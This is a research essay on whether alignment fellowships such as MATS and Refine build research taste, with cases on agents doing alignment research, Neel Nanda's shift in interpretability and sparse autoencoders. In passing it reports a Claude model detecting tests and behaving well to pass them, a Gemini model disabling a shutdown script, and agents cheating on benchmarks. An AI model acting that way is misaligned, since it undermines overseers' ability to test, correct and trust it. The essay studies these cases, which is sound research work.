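Some employers said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Suppose that 30 of 100 fellows could choose and run a good project alone, but mentors pick every fellow's question and correct them every week. If 90% of the independent fellows and 70% of the others finish with a strong paper, 27 independent fellows and 49 others will have one. An employer who picks one of these 76 at random has a 36% chance of hiring someone independent,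 only slightly better than the 30% chance among all fellows.

A programme that claims to have taught taste has the same problem. If an employer can't tell from a fellow's project whether she is independent, the programme can't use the project as evidence that she is. It would also have to show that she wasn't independent when she arrived. MATS acknowledged in 2024 that the necessary skills usually take years to develop and that its main research phase lasted ten weeks. It said that much of its success therefore depended on finding people who were already 90% of the way there.

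A second project would help employers more if the fellow chose it. Suppose the 76 people with strong papers now pick their own questions, and 70% of the independent ones and 20% of the others get a good result. About 19 of the 29 people who succeed twice, or 66%, would be independent. Hanna's follow-up, which she proposed and argued for, should interest an employer more than her first paper, though it wouldn't show where her judgment came from.

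Employers also asked for structured evaluations in which mentors rate each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence. These would be more useful than ordinary academic references, because employers would learn how generously each mentor rates. But a mentor might mark Hanna down just because the two of them still disagree about some of her ten ideas.

MATS runs a mentor-led programme, so its case for funding is stronger if mentors are scarce and fellowships are crucial for hiring. The complaint about three-month projects is more believable because it reflects badly on MATS's own three-month programme, although it also supports funding extensions. One person conducted all 23 of the later interviews and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. More importantly, employers were describing the people they want. They can know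 that taste is rare without knowing whether it comes from assigned projects, from years of argument, or from something people had before they applied.

### How mentors rate fellows' taste

Mentors have rated taste directly at least once. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that mentors' ratings averaged 7.2 out of 10 halfway through the ten-week research phase. Someone at 5 can tell when she is stuck but can't necessarily find a direction that will work. Someone at 8 can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and someone at 10 could lead a research team.

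Mentors therefore rated the typical fellow as nearly independent after about five weeks, although employers say three months is often too short to tell. Perhaps mentors see things in weekly meetings that employers can't see in a finished paper. Mentors may also be generous, since they tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves.

Fellows rated their own taste at the start and the end, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points. Their self-ratings rose more for technical skill (1.53 points) and for knowledge of other organisations' agendas (1.93). They couldn't see their earlier answers, and a fellow who discovers how hard it is to choose a direction might lower her rating even though she has improved. The true gain could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.35.

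The question also emphasizes tactical judgment, meaning how well someone can independently adjust a research direction, for example by noticing confusion or leaving an unproductive path. Hanna could deserve an 8 for her work on probes even if she has never asked whether probes are worth working on. And most mentors influenced their fellows' choice of project, and some assigned the topic. One fellow said that their mentor's advice on directions was consistently good and that they would have done far less valuable research alone. But the fellow may have learned what counts as valuable from the same mentor.

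Rocket and colleagues had no comparison group, but MATS could form one from rejected applicants. MATS had accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and 24% of fellows said that without the programme they might have done independent alignment research with no mentor. Some rejected applicants presumably did that. MATS could ask them and the fellows what they work on now and have outsiders judge the choices. Because mentors chose the fellows over the other applicants, the fairest comparison would be with those who were narrowly rejected.

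Later ratings are less helpful because they include no separate score for taste. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, covers four later cohorts whose mentors scored technical skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 25% if the four had been unrelated. Employers might therefore have learned little more from a separate taste score than whether the mentor thought well of the fellow.

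Someone who helps run MATS has acknowledged in an online discussion that a growing number of mentors care mainly about skill in carrying out research. Many of these mentors seem to assume the apprenticeship claim, that people can learn taste on the job, although they are best placed to test it.

Reviewers also grade the plans in which fellows justify their projects, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with the mentors' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 in one cohort and 0.11 and 0.06 in the next two. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 people, so the decline could be chance, but reviewers and mentors weren't picking out the same fellows. The grades didn't predict later publications either.

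### A taste test and the alumni surveys

Many mentors in the summer 2026 round had applicants take a test of research taste, which asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took it. In random pairs of one applicant whom some mentor wanted and one whom no mentor wanted, the wanted applicant scored higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors seem to have known the scores, so some may have used them when choosing. The test's correlation with the overall application score was only 0.03, so it could be measuring something that the rest of the application misses, or it could be fairly noisy.

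The 24 applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. A programme could measure fellows' growth by giving them a similar test at the start, at the end and a year later, but it would have to supervise each test.

Alumni surveys mostly cover careers. MATS received 123 replies to its survey in the third quarter of 2025, probably weighted towards people who had done well. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Research and technical skill were a single option, so the answers can't be used to distinguish getting better at choosing problems from getting better at writing code. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

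MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring problem choice, because founders have to decide what their organisation will work on. But it doesn't separate founders who are pursuing their mentor's agenda from those who have left it.

None of these surveys tracks which problems former fellows choose over time. MATS admits in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will build a system for collecting data on fellows' careers and research. It would take little effort to ask each former fellow every year what question she is working on, who first suggested it, and what would make her drop it.

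### When agents can extend an agenda

Employers told MATS they expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. Hanna's first project is mostly that kind of work. If an AI agent does it, she may lose the practice, or see the results of many more projects.

Agents already do well when someone has defined success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in fairly small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them in runs of about 30 minutes. The agents worked for up to 48 hours to raise the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks without making it noticeably worse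 at other tasks. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all the methods and human ideas were equally good, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 methods would score about 13 points too high on average and the best of four human ideas about 5, so the agents would win by about 8 points through luck.

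Another 60 runs matter more for apprenticeship. In half, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in the other half they chose their own direction. Starting from the researcher's idea didn't improve the results. This fits the earlier finding that experts struggled to predict which of two ideas would score higher. When scores arrive within an hour, a mentor's hunches about which method to try may not help much, and Hanna would gain little from spending three months developing the same hunches.

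But people had chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks, and no agent was assigned to check whether a benchmark measured the right thing. An agent told to raise the probe's score would probably have built the bigger classifier that Hanna's mentor rejected. Cheap agents could also make it harder for researchers to abandon a framing, because the agents would keep producing improvements on any agenda with good benchmarks, even if it was the wrong one.

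### When the agent has to decide what counts as an answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder job of investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

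The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

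These were mostly failures of tactical judgment, a skill Hanna practises every week. An agent might have listed the villain episode as a limitation and moved on, as Hanna might have done without her mentor. This evidence suggests that newcomers who hand the engineering to agents still have plenty of decisions to make and have more time for them.

With only two papers, the evidence is thin. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may do better, so it would be risky for Hanna to plan her career around agents staying bad at this.

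### More results from the same mentor

In the earlier error model, Hanna's estimate of a direction's value has an expected squared error of 3 if she finishes three projects a year. If agents let her finish twenty, the error falls to 0.45. However, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are so hard to supervise that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If her twenty results share an error of 1, her expected squared error is 1.45, which is still less than half of what it was with three projects, but further projects will never bring it below 1. Further projects also can't settle whether probes would catch a future model that knows about the probes.

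Some of the errors will be deliberate shortcuts. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as building training data to imitate the benchmark. Hanna would need to recognise such cheating in her own agents' work. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. If people learn to notice bad design by writing bad code themselves and dealing with the consequences, a newcomer who delegates from her first day may never learn to.

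Hanna's mentor won't have more time for her if she runs more projects. Rocket and colleagues found that in the 2023–24 cohort, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow. Over a twelve-week fellowship that would be 24 hours, enough to discuss one project in detail. If Hanna runs ten projects with agents, each would get 2.4 hours. She would see more outcomes but hear much less about why her mentor would have dropped seven of them at the start.

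She could make up for some of this by writing down what she expects, and why, before each run. She could then compare her predictions with real results instead of her mentor's opinions, provided that somebody checks the agents' work. MATS could also test whether early practice matters by asking a randomly chosen half of its fellows to work without agents for the first month. At the end, all the fellows would review the same flawed papers written by agents, and MATS would count the serious problems each one found. The expert reviews that Kirgis and colleagues have already released could form part of the answer key.

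## Cases from alignment research

MATS doesn't yet track which problems its former fellows choose, but a few researchers have publicly explained how their views changed. Neel Nanda has done this more than most, in long interviews since 2023 and in his team's writing.

### What Nanda kept from Olah's agenda

Nanda worried about advanced AI before he worked with Chris Olah. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he recalls reading early arguments about AI risk online and thinking they made sense. But nothing felt right in his three internships before he joined Olah, whom he calls a genius and the founder of a research field.

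That field was mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned. On the podcast AXRP in February 2023, Nanda compared this to recovering a program's source code from the version a computer runs. He said he held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding.

When Nanda was at Anthropic, Olah told him that he had made a real research contribution, which made him less insecure. Nanda became sure that he wanted to stay in the field only after he had left Anthropic and got a result from research he led himself. In that research, he studied a small network that had learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 7 makes 4. He found that the network represented each number as a rotation and combined the two rotations, much as a clock hand turns nine hours and then seven more.

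Nanda had worked under Olah for less than two years, and his new problem still relied on Olah's framing. It was worth solving only if networks contain algorithms that people can recover, and if studying small networks helps us understand large ones.

He was optimistic about both in 2023. He guessed that people could in principle explain most of what GPT-4 did, and thought researchers' lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than the models themselves. He also couldn't imagine switching to another area of alignment even if he came to believe it was twice as valuable, because he enjoyed interpretability and was good at it.

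By July 2025 Nanda's expectations had become more modest. Wiblin summarises the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda also said that interpreting small algorithmic tasks, the kind of work behind his own first success, was no longer very productive.

His team at Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and said its new proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability.

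| Part of the framing | Nanda in 2023 | His team in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the problem is | Advanced AI may deceive people or learn the wrong goals | Much the same |
| Which methods suit it | Looking inside models, often very small ones | The simplest method that works, on current models where possible |
| What counts as progress | Recovering the algorithm a model runs | Doing better on a task that bears on safety |

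Two results help explain the second and third rows. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They used a crude tool and only partly understood the model, but they still found a serious problem.

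The other result came from Nanda's own team. A Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, and the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and accept the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that he had thought the behaviour might be a real warning sign. His manager, who had always found it boring, was right. The team also gave up its belief that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

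Supporters of apprenticeship can point out that Nanda used what he had learned under Olah to find the limits of Olah's approach. Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to other safety problems. Nanda also changed the parts of his framing closest to Olah's agenda within a few years, but kept the view that advanced AI is dangerous, which he had held before working under Olah.

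I find that pattern striking, but feedback could explain it just as well as good training. Nanda could test his beliefs about methods on existing models, but no experiment so far could have shown whether future systems will be as dangerous as he fears. An inherited belief that nobody can test might have lasted just as long. He also told Wiblin that he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different view from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. His team changed its mind while other groups were reporting similar disappointments, so we don't know what he would have done if everyone near him had stayed optimistic.

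AI had also changed. In 2023 few models behaved in ways that raised questions like the ones about Claude and Gemini, so the earlier agenda may have been a reasonable choice at the time. The team still can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment. We also can't know what Nanda would have concluded if he had never met Olah. He might have reached the modest view sooner, or never have learned enough to hold it.

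### Sparse autoencoders and a practical test

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the biggest disappointment behind the team's change. When a language model reads text, its activations form long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one concept. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as bridges or bad weather.

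If $x$ is the original list and $d_i$ is the $i$th dictionary entry, the SAE looks for strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, that give a good approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point. A common way to train one is to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first part penalises a poor copy of the original list, and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither part measures whether the entries are concepts the model itself uses.

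Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers took up SAEs through their mentors. Nanda probably introduced some of them, since by July 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers and was taking on about eight MATS fellows every six months. In one project that his team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models hallucinate. They found dictionary entries that seemed to be active when the model could recall facts about a person or thing. By adjusting these entries, they could make the model hallucinate an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or decline a question it could have answered.

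Such findings suggested that SAEs were detecting something real. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they copied activations for a given number of entries. Google DeepMind later called this a significant tactical error, because nobody could say how accurate a copy had to be before it was useful. The team couldn't learn from hundreds of better scores whether the research direction was any good, just as a researcher can't learn this from one mentor's repeated verdicts.

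In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported a more practical test. They tried to detect harmful user requests, even those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They had predicted that a detector using only a few SAE entries would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

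The prediction was wrong. An ordinary linear probe, much like Hanna's, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's copy of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE was losing information the task needed.

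Smith and colleagues say this alone wouldn't have made them change course. But other groups had found weak results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team lowered the priority of SAE research and guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

### Did junior researchers lead or follow?

Junior researchers led the work in one of those other groups. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes under difficult conditions, such as having little data or some wrong labels. Simple methods did about as well or better. The paper first appeared in February, a month before the DeepMind results.

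The researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early results had misled them, and that the advantage of SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their conclusions were substantially more negative than in a post a few months earlier.

This is good evidence that people can test a favoured method and accept the result. But it doesn't show juniors correcting their seniors, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were coauthors of the paper and were running their own test at about the same time. Joshua Engels was still a doctoral student, and Nanda later persuaded him to leave early and join his team. The juniors did much of the work that changed people's minds, but alongside senior researchers who were already willing to ask the question.

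Other newcomers may have lagged behind. Nanda said in July 2025 that some people were still doing work that had been popular three years earlier, although he didn't say whether they were juniors. Someone could compare the share of MATS projects that used SAEs in Nanda's stream with the share in other streams, cohort by cohort. If his fellows moved away from SAEs first, being close to a mentor gave them early warning. If they kept using SAEs longer because they had already learned the method, that would look more like entrenchment.

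If Hanna's 2024 project had been to improve an SAE's score, she could have done everything her mentor asked and published a decent paper, but she would have found it hard to make the discovery alone. The practical test helped because it compared the SAE with a simpler alternative on a task that mattered for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Her mentor applies a similar test when he insists that her probe do better than simply asking the model whether it lied.

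But somebody still has to choose the test. A defender of SAEs could say that testing for a concept researchers already have in mind favours an ordinary probe, which learns from labelled examples. The DeepMind team partly agrees, and still thinks SAEs are useful for finding things nobody knew to look for, like the entries Obeso and Ferrando came across. The team also found SAEs helpful for spotting accidental patterns in its own data, although simpler methods may do that too.

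Later evidence supports the complaint about copying scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an artificial test in which the researchers knew the true features in advance. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A student who learned taste from how much variation SAEs reproduced would have learned to prefer designs that scored well but missed most of the true features.

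Fellows who join Nanda now will presumably absorb his lesson from all this, which is to try simple methods first and check findings on a practical task. That lesson is also a framing, and Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, doesn't fully share it. He likes practical tasks as a final check but doesn't find them especially helpful during the research. His team's work on Claude's tests began with curiosity about what would happen if they altered the model's activations. In one MATS project he supervised, the fellows tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found anything interesting. Google DeepMind grants that choosing a practical task at the start might have made that project fail. It attributes some of Lindsey's success to great research taste, and often recommends that less experienced researchers set themselves a tentative task instead of exploring freely.

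### Refine, a programme without agendas to extend

At least one programme, Refine, tried to avoid passing on a framing at all. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an alignment company, from August to October 2022. His argument in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* is close to the entrenchment claim, and he called MATS an "accelerated PhD" for existing agendas.

Refine paid five participants to develop their own ideas. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can come to know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote them up. He meant to act as a generalist who could find something of value in almost any approach. Five established researchers, including John Wentworth, agreed to assess at least some of the results.

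Shimi wanted people who would create radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written that November, he scored the programme zero out of five on that goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing work, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a gap in how the field recruits and supports people, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

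The participants seem to have been much happier with Refine. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Together they had published about 25 posts. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though other feedback was negative. The survey replies are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who have just spent three months in a small paid programme usually like the person who ran it.

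Supporters of apprenticeship can say that five capable people had freedom, money and regular feedback, and none of them produced what the programme was for. Shimi blamed the way he ran the programme more than the idea behind it. He had advertised mainly on websites popular with people already interested in AI risk, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Two of the five already knew the field well, and two others had thought about alignment a lot on their own. These four had probably absorbed much of the field's framing before he met them.

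The participants' work fits that explanation. In a post from the programme, one participant wrote up a plan by Vanessa Kosoy, whose agenda Shimi had held up as an example of the originality he wanted. Tamsin Leake, a participant who went on to found a research organisation, writes in *Orthogonal* that the organisation largely shares the model of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups. Starting from an existing model may have been the right choice, since an original agenda can easily be worse than the ones it replaces.

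The score is weak evidence of how well such programmes could work. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Even with a 45% chance each, the group would produce none about 5% of the time. Three months is also very short, since Alon's students wait that long before committing to a single problem and Shimi was asking for a whole agenda.

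Refine also had no comparison group. When a reader asked for similar figures from MATS, Shimi didn't know of any. Five MATS fellows chosen at random might well have scored zero too, though they hadn't been asked to attempt the same task.

Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it put off the harder work of finding out what would solve alignment, and he wanted to do that work himself. He also thought MATS was doing a great job and had begun to show fellows more of the field than their mentor's view. In the comments, someone from the 2021–22 MATS pilot recalled that it was more open-ended than later rounds and said this had been helpful at the time.

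### The cases that nobody writes up

None of these cases includes a former fellow who has an agenda that contradicts the mentor's and explains why. Detailed first-person accounts of that kind from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Engels comes closest, but he turned against a method at about the same time as Nanda and then went to work for him. Fellows who disagree more sharply may keep quiet about it while they still need a reference. If Hanna decided that probes were a dead end, for example, she could apply for a different kind of job and let her mentor assume she had got a better offer.

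The cases here are also few and unusually prominent. Nanda leads a team at one of the largest AI companies, SAEs were one of the field's biggest bets, and Shimi publicly gave his own programme a score of zero. These cases are on record because someone changed course and wrote about it. A researcher who still accepts a mentor's framing after six years has no such change to report, whether because the framing was right or because she never found a way to test it.
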